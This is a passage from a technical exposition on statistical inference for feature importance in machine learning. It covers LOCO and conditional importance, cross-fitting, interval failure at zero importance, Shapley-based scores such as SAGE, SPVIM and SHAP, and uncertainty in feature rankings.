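The surprising part is that an interval built directly on this difference can be valid for the population value. In most problems of this kind, errors in flexible models leave a bias that the analyst must estimate and subtract. Here $f_0$ sits at the top of a hill. Near the top the ground is flat, so a small step away from $f_0$ hardly lowers $V$. For $R^2$, the drop is exactly

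$$V(f_0)-V(\hat f)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f(X)-f_0(X))^2\right]}{\sigma_Y^2}.$$

The standard error of the score shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. The bias is negligible beside it if the squared error of each model shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, or equivalently, if the typical distance between $\hat f$ and $f_0$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 rows, a model that differs from the best predictor by 0.1 standard deviations of the outcome adds a bias of 0.01, which is about as large as the standard error often is at that sample size.

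Analysts cannot check this condition on real data because $f_0$ is unknown. For a function of $d$ features with $s$ derivatives, the best possible worst-case rate is $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, and Verdinelli and Wasserman note that the condition then requires $s>d/2$. With 20 features, the function would need more than ten derivatives. If it has only two, the rate is $n^{-1/12}$, and halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many rows. Functions that depend on few features, or that are sums of simple parts, are easier to learn, and most of the hope that the method will work in practice depends on $f_0$ having such structure.

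### The influence function and cross-fitting

If the condition holds, the score behaves in large samples as if the analyst knew both best predictors and averaged one number per row. The influence function gives these numbers. For the squared-error version without the division by $\sigma_Y^2$, the number for row $i$ is $\Delta_i-\psi_j$, where $\Delta_i$ is the loss difference of the row. For $R^2$ it is

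$$\varphi_i=\frac{\Delta_i}{\sigma_Y^2}-\psi_j\,\frac{(Y_i-\mathbb{E}[Y])^2}{\sigma_Y^2},$$

where the last term accounts for having to estimate the variance of the outcome. The standard error is the standard deviation of the $\varphi_i$ divided by $\sqrt n$. Influence functions also provide a standard error for the AUC, which has no loss for single rows.

The squared-error version is computed the same way as the mean-based LOCO interval around two fitted models. An analyst can therefore interpret the same result as an interval for either model importance, which requires few assumptions, or population importance, which requires the rate condition.

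Williamson and colleagues use cross-fitting, which keeps training and test rows apart and still scores every row:

1. Divide the rows into $K$ folds, for example five.
2. For each fold, train one model with the feature and one without it on the other folds.
3. Compute the importance and the influence values on the fold itself.
4. Average the $K$ importance scores, and average the $K$ variance estimates.

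The training sets overlap, as they do for refits, but the interval has no Nadeau-Bengio correction. Each row is tested only once, and training noise affects this score only through the models' squared errors.

Williamson and colleagues provide the method in their R package vimp. They tested it on 1,000 data sets at each of several sizes between 100 and 4,000 rows. The probability of the binary outcome depended smoothly on two independent normal features, whose true importances under classification accuracy were 0.136 and 0.236. The learners were a correctly specified regression, an additive model, a random forest and the Super Learner, which combines several learners with weights chosen by cross-validation. With cross-fitting, the coverage of the 95% intervals rose to 95% for all four learners as the number of rows grew. Without it, the coverage for the forest and the Super Learner never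 reached 95%. Cross-fitting the score but not its standard error also reduced coverage.

In small samples, adding many useless features biased the scores of the useful ones and lowered coverage, but both problems faded with more rows. These tests favour the method, because a smooth function of two features is about the easiest case for the rate condition. The results do not carry over to every learner and function, as the forest with 0% coverage at 10,000 rows shows. Verdinelli and Wasserman also found that standard errors from influence functions were often too small, and instead estimated them from the spread of the scores across five folds.

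Williamson and colleagues used population importance to study which parts of HIV's surface protein help predict whether an antibody called VRC01 can neutralise the virus. Using data on 611 viruses, they measured how much each of 13 groups of features added to a baseline of the region where the infected person lived, rather than to all the other groups. The sites where the virus binds to human cells were among the top five groups under both accuracy and the AUC, as laboratory experiments had suggested. However, the sizes of the importances and their p-values depended strongly on the measure.

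### When features share information

The population value of LOCO shrinks when features are correlated, so even a correct interval for it can puzzle readers. In a linear model, this value is $\beta_j^2$ times the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. *Disentangled Feature Importance* includes a proof that LOCO and half the conditional importance have the same population value under squared error, whatever the true function, so switching between them does not change the treatment of shared information.

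Verdinelli and Wasserman tried to remove the effect of correlation by defining the target as the value LOCO would have if feature $j$ kept its distribution and its effect but were independent of the other features. For a linear model, this is $\beta_j^2$ times the full variance of the feature. The estimate requires predictions for combinations that never occur in the data, and its error now grows in proportion to the models' errors rather than to their squares. In four simulations with 10,000 rows each, the fully flexible version had coverage between 0% and 88%. A version that assumes a linear effect of the feature, plus interactions, did best, with coverage above 84% in most settings, but its coverage fell to 30% in one setting with forests and to 0% in one with linear models. In 2023, Verdinelli and Wasserman concluded that no measure is perfect and recommended a slightly modified LOCO.

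They also described a way to get an interval when the standard error is too hard to compute, as it is for this target. The HulC (hull-based confidence) divides the data into six blocks, estimates the importance separately in each, and reports the lowest and highest of the six values. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, all six fall on the same side of the truth, and the interval misses it, with a probability of $2\times(1/2)^6$, or about 3%. However, each model trains on only about 13% of the rows, which increases model bias, so the interval is a more reliable guide to how the estimates vary than to importance in the population.

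*Disentangled Feature Importance* instead transforms the features into independent ones, computes the importance of those, and passes it back to the original features. Suppose that two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.8 and that the outcome is the first feature plus noise, so the explained variance is 1. LOCO assigns 0.36 to the first feature and 0 to the second, whereas this method assigns 0.68 and 0.32. Its scores add up to the explained variance and have influence-function intervals under rate conditions like those for LOCO. But a feature can have a positive score without explaining any variance beyond the others, and the split depends on the chosen transformation.

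### Conditional importance with a correction

Conditional importance has an advantage over LOCO for features that add no information beyond the other features. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026) study a version in which the analyst predicts feature $j$ from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors across rows, and adds them back to the predictions to get replacement values. They prove that the score of a feature that adds nothing goes to zero if either the replacement values have the right distribution or the model does not depend on the feature. This property is called double robustness.

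The reason is in the bias formula for squared error, where every term contains the difference between the model's predictions for correct and incorrect replacement values. That difference is zero if the replacement values are correct or if the model ignores the feature. LOCO has no such protection, because it trains two models separately and the bias disappears only if their errors happen to cancel. In a linear setting, Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, for useless features, the bias of conditional importance shrinks quadratically and that of LOCO only linearly. This fits the xplainfi example, where LOCO intervals for two useless features lay above zero and the lower limits from conditional predictive impact did not.

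Double robustness applies only when a feature's true importance is zero. For a useful feature, the cautious learner that finds 80% of the slope still gives a score 20% too low. Reyero Lobo and colleagues modify the method to estimate the population LOCO, and prove that no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

Another way to correct the bias is to estimate it from the influence function. For conditional importance, the average of the influence values over the data approximates the error of the uncorrected score, and a one-step correction simply adds this average. Wang, Zhou and Hooker (2024), in *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance*, replace the single step with a series of small ones, using a technique from causal inference called targeted learning:

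1. Train a model, and estimate the distributions of feature $j$ and of the outcome given the other features.
2. Compute the importance and the influence values under the estimated distributions.
3. Shift the distributions slightly in the direction of the influence function, by the amount that makes the data most likely.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the best shift is zero. The average influence value is then zero as well, so nothing remains to correct.
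5. Take the standard error from the spread of the influence values.

One sufficient condition is that the model and both estimated distributions converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The method estimates these distributions instead of fitting LOCO's second prediction model. This may be harder, because a whole distribution is usually harder to estimate than an average.

Wang and colleagues compared the two corrections on 80 simulated data sets of 1,500 rows, with a linear outcome, a coefficient of 5 and correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. Targeted learning had higher coverage and lower bias with forests and support vector machines, but did worse with additive models when the correlation was high. With 80 data sets, a measured coverage near 95% has a standard error of more than two percentage points, so only large differences in coverage are informative. A coefficient of 5 is far from zero, so the comparison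 doesn't show how either correction behaves for weak features.

### Why a true importance of zero breaks the interval

The difficulty appears in a problem without machine learning. Suppose $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ are normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, and the target is $\psi=\mu^2$. Verdinelli and Wasserman use this example because importance under squared error is also a squared quantity. The natural estimate is the squared sample mean, $\bar Y^2$. Its influence function is $2\mu(Y_i-\mu)$, so its standard error is about $2|\mu|/\sqrt n$.

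If $\mu=1$ and $n=100$, the estimate is close to normal around 1, with a standard error of 0.2, and the usual interval works. If $\mu=0$, the influence function is zero for every observation, and the estimate equals $1/n$ times the square of a standard normal variable. The estimate is therefore strongly skewed and never negative. Its average falls from 0.01 with 100 rows to 0.0001 with 10,000, so the error shrinks at the rate $n^{-1}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

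Because $\mu$ is unknown, an analyst uses $\bar Y$ in its place, which gives the interval $\bar Y^2\pm1.96\times2|\bar Y|/\sqrt n$. Its coverage depends on how far $\mu$ is from zero in standard errors of the mean ($1/\sqrt n$).

| Distance of $\mu$ from zero, in standard errors | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 86% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 10 | 95% |

The interval covers too often when $\mu$ is zero and too rarely when $\mu$ is close to zero. More data move the undercoverage closer to zero but do not remove it. Coverage is lowest at a $\mu$ of about 0.15 with 100 rows, and about 0.015 with 10,000 rows. For any fixed $\mu$ other than zero, coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows, but at every sample size there is some $\mu$ for which coverage is 86%.

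Importance has the same problem and an additional one. When feature $j$ adds nothing, the best predictors with and without it are the same function, so their losses are equal in every row. The fitted models still differ slightly. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 rows and the noise has variance 1. The full model's root-mean-square error relative to the best predictor is 0.07, the reduced model's is 0.05, and the two models' errors are unrelated. The bias is then $0.05^2-0.07^2=-0.0024$. The loss differences are so small that the standard error of their mean is about 0.0017, so a 95% interval covers the true value of zero only about 71% of the time. For a feature with an importance of 0.25, the same bias is less than a quarter of the standard error, and coverage is 94%.

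The $n^{-1/4}$ condition is therefore not enough when the true importance is zero. In that case the standard error shrinks along with the distance between the two models, and the bias becomes negligible only if the models converge faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which flexible learners cannot do. Williamson and colleagues conclude that a test that evaluates both models on the same rows may reject a true zero too often or almost never, depending on the learner.

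An analyst can get an interval for the squared mean $\mu^2$ by computing the ordinary 95% interval for $\mu$ and squaring every value in it. The result has at least 95% coverage for every $\mu$, and its length shrinks like $1/n$ when $\mu$ is near zero. This method does not carry over to a flexible importance score, because the score depends on the difference between two whole functions rather than on a single number, and no interval of that accuracy exists for those functions.

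### Three ways to keep the interval wide enough

Williamson and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring the two models on different rows. They divide the data into twice as many folds as before, use the odd-numbered folds to estimate $V(f_0)$ and the even-numbered ones to estimate $V(f_{0,-j})$, and train on all the other folds each time. Neither estimate has an influence function of zero unless the features together predict nothing. Because the two estimates use different rows, their variances add and the standard error stays away from zero.

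In the simulations with two useful and two useless features, these intervals had near 95% coverage for a useless feature at all sample sizes. The associated test rejected at the correct rate with cross-fitting and too often without it. The same construction can also test whether importance exceeds a threshold such as 0.01. This is often more sensible than testing against zero, because with enough rows even a trivial importance differs significantly from zero.

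The drawback is that the comparison is no longer paired. When both models predict the same row, most of the noise in that row's outcome cancels in the difference, but it doesn't when they predict different rows.

Verdinelli and Wasserman keep the paired estimate and widen the interval directly. In 2021 they replaced the standard error with

$$\sqrt{\text{se}^2+c^2/n},\qquad c=(\text{Var}[Y])^2,$$

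and in 2023 they instead added $s/\sqrt n$ to each end, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Near zero the estimate's own error is much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, so the widened interval contains the true value almost always.

Dai, Shen and Pan similarly add random noise of order $1/\sqrt n$ to the estimate, choosing its size by permuting the data many times. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider the noise unnecessary and the permutations computationally demanding, and point out that all three remedies essentially widen the interval by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$.

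The increase in width can vary a great deal. Suppose there are 1,000 rows, the noise has variance 1, the other features explain a variance of 1, and feature $j$ is normal and independent of them. If both models are perfect, the 95% intervals extend the following distances on each side of the LOCO score.

| Interval | True importance 0.25 | True importance 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, no remedy | 0.07 | close to 0 |
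| Separate folds | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Widened, 2021 formula | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Widened, 2023 formula | 0.11 | 0.04 |

With separate folds, the useful feature's interval is three times as wide as the paired interval, so matching the paired width would take nine times as many rows. The feature's interval barely excludes zero with separate folds and includes zero with the 2021 formula.

Another drawback of the widened intervals is that their width relative to the importance depends on the units of the outcome. Importance under squared error is in squared units, whereas the added term is in fourth powers of the unit in the 2021 formula and in plain units in the 2023 one. If the analyst records the outcome in millimetres instead of centimetres, the importance grows by a factor of 100, and the widening relative to it becomes 100 times larger under the 2021 formula and ten times smaller under the 2023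 one. Verdinelli and Wasserman report that their method is insensitive to the choice of the constant $c$, which is true of its validity in large samples but not of its width. Setting $c$ equal to the variance of the outcome, or standardising the outcome first, would remove the dependence on units.

### Testing first, then computing an interval

Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, treat zero as a separate case. Their target is the share of the outcome's variance that depends on a factor, which under their assumptions equals the $R^2$ importance. They first test whether this share is zero by repeatedly shuffling the factor's column and recomputing the estimated importance. The p-value is the fraction of data sets, counting the original, whose estimated importance is at least as large as the original's. If the test rejects zero at the 5% level, the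 procedure returns the ordinary paired interval. Otherwise, it returns the single value 0.

Neither step needs a stricter level. If the true importance is zero, the answer can be wrong only when the test rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time. If it is a fixed positive number, the test almost always rejects once there are enough rows, and the ordinary interval then has its usual coverage. The procedure needs no extra noise or data split, and the test is exact at any sample size.

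The test requires independent factors, because shuffling a correlated column would change the data even if the factor had no effect. Randomised experiments satisfy this by design. Zhang and Gao reanalysed one in which 1,396 people chose between pairs of fictional immigrants with randomly assigned attributes. They found positive importance for six attributes, but not for gender. Job plans and the combination of education and profession ranked highest. Zhang and Gao also extended the method to factors that are independent given certain other variables. Most observational data, such as blood markers, meet neither condition.

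Coverage is again weakest just beside zero. In the squared-mean example, when $\mu$ is one standard error from zero, a 5% test rejects zero only 17% of the time. The procedure wrongly returns the value 0 the other 83% of the time, so its coverage is 17%. Coverage is 51% at two standard errors and 85% at three. The plain interval's coverage never fell below 86%. The proof by Zhang and Gao covers zero and each fixed positive value, but not values that get closer to zero as the sample grows.

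They mention a variant that returns the range from zero to infinity whenever the test does not reject. In the squared-mean example, this raises coverage to at least 93% everywhere. But the analyst then gets no upper limit on the importance of an undetected feature, and someone who wants to drop a feature often needs one.

In 2021 and again in 2023, Verdinelli and Wasserman described the ideal interval as an unsolved problem. Such an interval would have correct coverage for every true importance, including values that approach zero as the data grow, and its length would be of order $n^{-1/2}$ for important features and $n^{-1}$ for useless ones. In November 2026, Zhang and Gao listed the same three widening remedies as the main approaches, and added a 2023 method by Hudson, whose estimate reaches both rates but has no valid intervals near zero. By their account, the problem is still unsolved.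 An analyst who wants correct coverage near zero has to accept an interval of order $n^{-1/2}$ there. With 10,000 rows in the squared-mean example, widening with $c=1$ makes the interval about 50 times as long as the estimate's own error requires.

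## Intervals for Shapley-based importance

A Shapley-based score averages a feature's contribution over every subset of the other features. Most data sets have too many subsets to compute, so software samples them, which adds another source of error.

### The formula and its cost

Let $v(S)$ be the amount by which the expected loss falls when predictions use the features in a subset $S$ instead of no features at all. Adding feature $j$ to the subset then brings a gain of $v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)$. With $p$ features, the Shapley score of feature $j$ is

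$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}G_j(k),$$

where $G_j(k)$ is the average gain over all subsets of $k$ other features. Each subset size counts equally, so when there are many subsets of one size, each of them gets a small weight. One gets the same score by adding the features one by one in a random order, recording how much $v$ rises when feature $j$ joins, and averaging over all possible orders.

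In the earlier example, the outcome is $Y=ZW+\varepsilon$ and $Q$ is an imperfect copy of $Z$ with correlation 0.8. Under squared error, no feature has value by itself, $Z$ and $W$ together are worth 1, and $Q$ and $W$ together are worth 0.64. The score of $Z$ has four terms.

| Features already present | Weight | Gain from adding $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 |
| $W$ | 1/6 | 1 |
| $Q$ | 1/6 | 0 |
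| $W$ and $Q$ | 1/3 | 0.36 |

The weighted sum is 0.29. Scoring all three features requires $v$ for $2^3=8$ subsets, and each further feature doubles that number. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and a hospital's forty blood markers have 1.1 trillion. Packages such as xplainfi therefore draw random orders of the features and average each feature's gain across them. With forty features, 100 orders require only 4,001 subsets.

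### Three uncertainties in one example

Suppose that the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1 and that an analyst scores the perfect model, $ZW$, on 1,000 test rows.

Sampling subsets is one source of error. In the six possible orders of the three features, the gain from $Z$ is 0, 0, 0, 0.36, 0.36 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.36. An average over 100 random orders therefore has a standard error of 0.036. Averaging over 10,000 orders reduces it to 0.004 and requires only more computing time.

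The finite data set also causes error. Even if the analyst uses all six orders, a different sample of 1,000 rows would give a different score. The standard error from this source is 0.031, and using more orders does not reduce it.

The fitted model is a third source of uncertainty, because in practice an analyst does not have the perfect model. If a forest learns only half of the interaction and predicts $0.5ZW$, the importance of $Z$ to that forest is 0.215 instead of 0.287. A forest trained on another sample might learn 70% of the interaction, which would give a score of 0.261. The spread between test rows does not measure this difference between forests.

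### SAGE and its convergence intervals

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced SAGE and a confidence interval for its scores in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. Each iteration of their algorithm draws one row and one random feature order, and records the drop in loss as each feature is added. After $n$ iterations, the standard error for feature $j$ is $\sigma_j/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of its recorded drops in loss. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a small share, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

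In the example, this rule stops after about 305,000 iterations, and the 95% interval for $Z$ is the score ± 0.006. A new test set would typically change the score by 0.031, so the interval contains the importance of $Z$ to the model in only about 16% of samples. The interval measures how close the computation is to its final value for these 1,000 rows, much like the interval from the spread between shuffles in permutation importance.

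Burk and colleagues use the same variances in xplainfi to decide when to stop, but they don't offer the intervals as statistical inference "because their coverage is unclear". Covert and colleagues show that a SAGE score is the mean, over all rows, of a Shapley value for each row's loss. For a fixed model, a simple alternative is therefore to average over many feature orders within each row, then compute the standard error from the spread between rows, as with per-row loss differences.

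Neither interval accounts for a shortcut in the algorithm. SAGE's definition draws the missing features from their distribution given the features that are present, which is called conditional SAGE. In practice, Covert and colleagues use marginal SAGE, which draws the missing features from their overall distribution and ignores their correlations with the features present. In the example, marginal SAGE gives 0.5 to $Z$, 0.5 to $W$ and 0 to $Q$, while conditional SAGE gives 0.29, 0.61 and 0.11. A marginal interval around 0 for $Q$ can be correct, since the model does not use $Q$, and still exclude the conditional value of 0.11.

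### SPVIM and the population

SAGE scores one fitted model, whereas SPVIM (Shapley population variable importance measure; Williamson and Feng, 2020) defines $v(S)$ as the predictive value of the best possible predictor that uses only the features in $S$. Predictive value can be measured by $R^2$ or classification accuracy, as in the framework of Williamson and colleagues. The outcome in the example has variance 2, so the $R^2$ scores are half the squared-error scores: 0.14 for $Z$, 0.30 for $W$ and 0.05 for $Q$.

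Each subset of features has its own best predictor, so the analyst has to train a separate model for each sampled subset. Williamson and Feng let the number of sampled subsets grow in proportion to the number of rows, and their standard error includes the error from both sampling subsets and having finite data. As with other intervals for population importance, the interval accounts for the fitted models only if their errors shrink fast enough, and here this must hold for every subset.

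The problem at zero arises less often than with LOCO, because redundant features such as $Q$ have positive Shapley scores, but a pure noise feature still has a score of zero.

### Conditional importance without refitting

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, proposes an interval that requires no retraining. The method divides up the variance of a model's predictions instead of the reduction in loss, so it doesn't use the outcomes.

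1. Split the rows into three folds. For each fold, estimate the joint distribution of the features from the other two, using a copula, a function that describes how features depend on each other separately from the distribution of each one.
2. For each row, go through 30 random orders of the features. At each step, draw 20 sets of values for the missing features given those present, and average the model's predictions.
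3. Compute the squared distance between this average and the full prediction, and record how much it falls when feature $j$ joins.
4. Average over the orders to get one number per row. The mean of these numbers is the score, and their spread gives the standard error.

Step 3 needs a correction because an average of 20 draws is noisy, and the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average. If the true distance is 1 and the noise in the average has variance 0.2, the squared distance averages 1.2 instead of 1. Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, computes the distance from each, and multiplies the two distances. The errors of the halves are independent, so the product is correct on average.

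If the model is the best predictor, this importance equals the squared-error version of SPVIM's target. Under squared error, the best predictor from a subset of features is the average outcome given that subset, so SPVIM is conditional, although Gnasso describes that earlier framework as closer to the marginal version.

Gnasso tested the 95% intervals on data sets of 500 rows with the known function $2x_1+x_2+x_3$ and two useless features. When all five features were independent, coverage over 100 data sets was between 91% and 96%. Coverage fell when $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, in tests on 60 data sets per setting.

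| Correlation | Coverage for $x_1$ | Coverage for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

At a correlation of 0.9, coverage for $x_1$ fell as the sample grew, from 76% with 500 rows (in a separate run) to 62% with 1,000 and 46% with 2,000. Gnasso attributes the low coverage to near-collinearity, which makes the conditional distributions hard to estimate, and recommends scoring strongly correlated features as a group or using a bootstrap standard error.

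The sampling of orders explains the numbers better. At a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ gains 8.41 if it joins before $x_2$ and 0.76 if it joins after, and the true score, 4.585, is the midpoint. With only 30 orders, the share in which $x_1$ comes first can easily be 40% or 60%. If each fold uses its own 30 orders for all of its rows, the sampling alone gives the score a standard deviation of 0.40, however many rows there are. The per-row spread doesn't capture this error, because all rows in a fold share it. Adding it to the standard errors Gnasso reports gives predictions close to the results.

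| Rows | Standard deviation of the score, reported | Predicted | Coverage, reported | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 76% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 62% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 46% | 51% |

Gnasso notes that the error from sampling orders is negligible if there are at least about as many orders as rows, but uses 30 orders throughout. A check with 15 and 60 orders showed no material change, but it used independent features and an additive function, for which the order makes no difference on average. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to draw more orders, or to draw new ones for every row so that the spread between rows includes this error.

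When the features had a form of dependence that the copula could not represent, coverage was 80% for one feature in the dependent pair and 88% for the other. The simulations used the true function, so they do not test the effect of fitting a model. If a fitted model's slopes were 90% of their true values, its importance scores would be 81% of theirs.

Gnasso also applied the interval to 800 concrete samples, with a gradient boosting model (a sum of small trees) that predicts strength from eight features. All eight were significant, and age scored highest, at 108 with a standard error of 5.6. But the ingredients of a concrete mix depend on each other, so these intervals may have the same shortfall as those for the simulated data.

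Even a correct conditional interval can mislead an auditor. In another simulation, the model was $2x_1+x_3$, which ignores $x_2$, but $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The conditional importance of $x_2$ is therefore 1.28, and its interval excluded zero in all 60 data sets. The marginal importance of $x_2$ is zero, and its interval excluded zero in 5% of the data sets.

### Mean absolute SHAP

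For each row, SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and the average prediction among the features. The bar charts in SHAP software usually show the mean absolute value of each feature's contributions, not SAGE or SPVIM. For the model $ZW$, the marginal SHAP value of $Z$ in a row is $zw/2$, and its mean absolute value is 0.32.

If the analyst treats the model as fixed, the spread of the absolute values between rows gives a standard error of 0.012 for 1,000 rows. But a forest that predicts $0.5ZW$ would have a mean absolute SHAP of 0.16, with a tight interval around it. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct intervals for the population version, which uses the true average outcome given the features instead of a fitted model. Let $\phi(x)$ be the resulting SHAP value of one feature in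 a row with features $x$. Their targets are

$$\theta_p=\mathbb{E}\left[|\phi(X)|^p\right],$$

where $p$ now denotes a power. It is 1 for the mean absolute value and 2 for the mean square.

Inserting an estimate $\hat\phi$ into this formula doesn't work, because the estimate's errors affect the result in proportion to their size. With the mean square, for example, if the true value in a row is 1 and the estimate is 0.9, the squared estimate is 0.81, which is 0.19 too low. The correction adds the slope of the square at the estimate, $2\times0.9$, times the estimate's error of 0.1. This gives 0.99, which is only 0.01 too low, the square of the estimate's error.

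The true $\phi(x)$ is unknown, so the correction replaces it with a SHAP calculation from the fitted model, in which a second row supplies the values of the missing features. The fitted model has errors, so another term compares its prediction for the second row with that row's actual outcome. The estimate is the average over all pairs of rows.

The absolute value is harder because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Apart from the model's own errors, the corrected value for a row is the true SHAP value times the sign of the estimate. If the true value is 0.01 and the estimate is −0.02, the result is −0.01. The correction therefore fails for rows near zero, and many rows can be there, since a feature may not matter for part of the population. Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|u|$ with the smooth function

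$$|u|\tanh(\beta|u|),$$

which is nearly equal to $|u|$ except close to zero. With $\beta=10$, a value of 1 stays at 1.00 and a value of 0.1 becomes 0.076. A larger $\beta$ reduces this distortion but makes the curve bend more sharply, which magnifies the errors in $\hat\phi$. If the SHAP values have a bounded density near zero, $\beta$ must grow faster than $n^{1/4}$. The estimated SHAP values then have to converge faster than $n^{-3/8}$, compared with $n^{-1/4}$ for the mean square. With 10,000 rows, and ignoring constants, that is an error of 0.03 instead of 0.1.

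The theory also limits how strongly features can be correlated, because the marginal version needs predictions for combinations of feature values that are rare in real data. For two normally distributed features, the correlation must be below 0.5, which excludes $Z$ and $Q$.

Whitehouse and colleagues do not report the coverage of these intervals. Their experiment measures the error of the estimated SHAP values, using five features, neural networks and six random seeds. As the number of rows rose from 500 to 20,000, the mean squared error of their best version fell from 0.681 to 0.141, a factor of 4.8. The convergence condition for the mean square corresponds to a fall by a factor of more than 6.3 over this range, and the condition for the mean absolute value to a factor of about 16 or more. With six seeds, the first shortfall could be due to chance, but the second is large. For the mean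 absolute SHAP value, which most charts show, there is a proof for large samples but little sign that its conditions hold at ordinary sample sizes.

For a useless feature, the SHAP values are all zero and the usual interval breaks down, as it does for other population scores. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest a fixed lower limit for the estimated standard deviation, which keeps the interval wide enough. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, study which variables explain why a treatment helps some people more than others, and avoid the problem by working with signed values. They smooth the curve of Shapley values across people and test whether the smoothed curve is zero everywhere. This works because signed values, unlike squares, can fall on either side of zero. Their confidence bands are for the smoothed curve, not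 for a single overall score.

### Credible intervals for single predictions

Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, compute intervals for individual people's SHAP values. Their method, RuleSHAP, fits a linear regression whose inputs are the features themselves and yes-or-no rules taken from decision trees, such as "age above 50 and glucose above 6". Because few terms are expected to matter, the regression uses a horseshoe prior, which pulls most coefficients close to zero but leaves large ones almost unchanged. The fit produces many plausible sets of coefficients. RuleSHAP computes a person's SHAP values for each set and uses the spread of those values to form the intervals.

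The intervals thus include uncertainty about the fitted model, unlike intervals for a fixed model. Uncertainty about the rules is harder to include, because the same data determine both the rules and their coefficients. Spadaccini and colleagues therefore grow each tree on new artificial outcomes, drawn around a first forest's predictions. Without this step, rules that fit the noise can make useless features look significant. Spadaccini and colleagues applied the method to cholesterol and blood pressure in a Dutch cohort and found interactions among features such as age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index and glucose.

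A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data, the model and the prior. People often misread confidence intervals this way. However, a credible interval doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for every true value. Suppose that an estimate has a standard error of 1 and that the prior for the true effect is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The credible interval then has 99% coverage if the effect is 0, 78% if it is 2 and 41% if it is 3. Coverage is 95% only when averaged over the prior. The horseshoe prior shrinks large effects towards 0 less than this normal prior does, so its intervals should cover them better.

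Spadaccini and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each of 500, 1,000 and 3,000 rows and counted how often the intervals excluded zero. A useless feature has a true SHAP value of zero, so this count gives the coverage. For a useful feature, the count measures the power to detect an effect, but not whether the interval contains the true value.

### Robustness ranges for trees

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, compute a range that has no probability attached. They keep a tree's structure fixed and calculate how far a SHAP value could move if a few training rows of unknown class were added. If 20 of the 50 rows in a leaf are positive, the leaf predicts 0.40, and two more rows could change this to between 20/52 = 0.385 and 22/52 = 0.423. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, so an algorithm can find the placement of the new rows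 that moves it the most. For one person in a diabetes data set, the contribution of glucose had a size of 0.137, with a range from 0.133 to 0.141 for two added rows.

The range always contains every value that two such rows could produce in that tree, but it may be much narrower than a confidence interval. For the leaf with 50 rows, a 95% confidence interval for the share of positives is about 0.27 wide, and the range is 0.04 wide. With 5,000 rows, the widths are 0.027 and 0.0004, because the width of the range is inversely proportional to the number of rows, and that of the confidence interval only to its square root.

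Zhu and colleagues compared the widths of their ranges with the spread of SHAP values over 100 models trained on bootstrap samples. Across four data sets, the rank correlation was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests. The ranges can therefore help identify which SHAP values in a forest would change most with retraining. However, the rank correlation would be the same if every range were ten times too narrow, so it is not evidence of coverage.

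## Uncertainty in feature rankings

Most readers use an importance chart to rank features. A geneticist with money for three laboratory experiments wants to know the top three genes, whatever their exact scores. Confidence intervals for individual scores don't show how certain the ranking is, because the ranking depends on the differences between scores.

In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) give an example with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from seven features. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 rows and ranked the features in each by mean absolute SHAP value. The model was the same every time, but the working-day indicator came fourth and the month fifth in 69% of the samples, and the two swapped places in 29%.

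### Overlapping intervals

In an invented example, an analyst computes two permutation importances on the same test rows. Temperature scores 0.50 and humidity 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.05. The 95% intervals run from 0.40 to 0.60 and from 0.30 to 0.50, so they overlap. The variance of the difference between the scores is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi_A-\hat\phi_B)=\text{se}_A^2+\text{se}_B^2-2r\,\text{se}_A\,\text{se}_B,$$

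where $r$ is the correlation between the two scores over repeated test sets. Scores from the same rows are often correlated, partly because both subtract the same original loss. If $r$ is 0.8, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.032 and an interval from 0.04 to 0.16, which is clearly above zero. If $r$ is 0, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24. The analyst doesn't need to estimate $r$, because she can subtract the two loss differences in each row and compute the standard error of the results.

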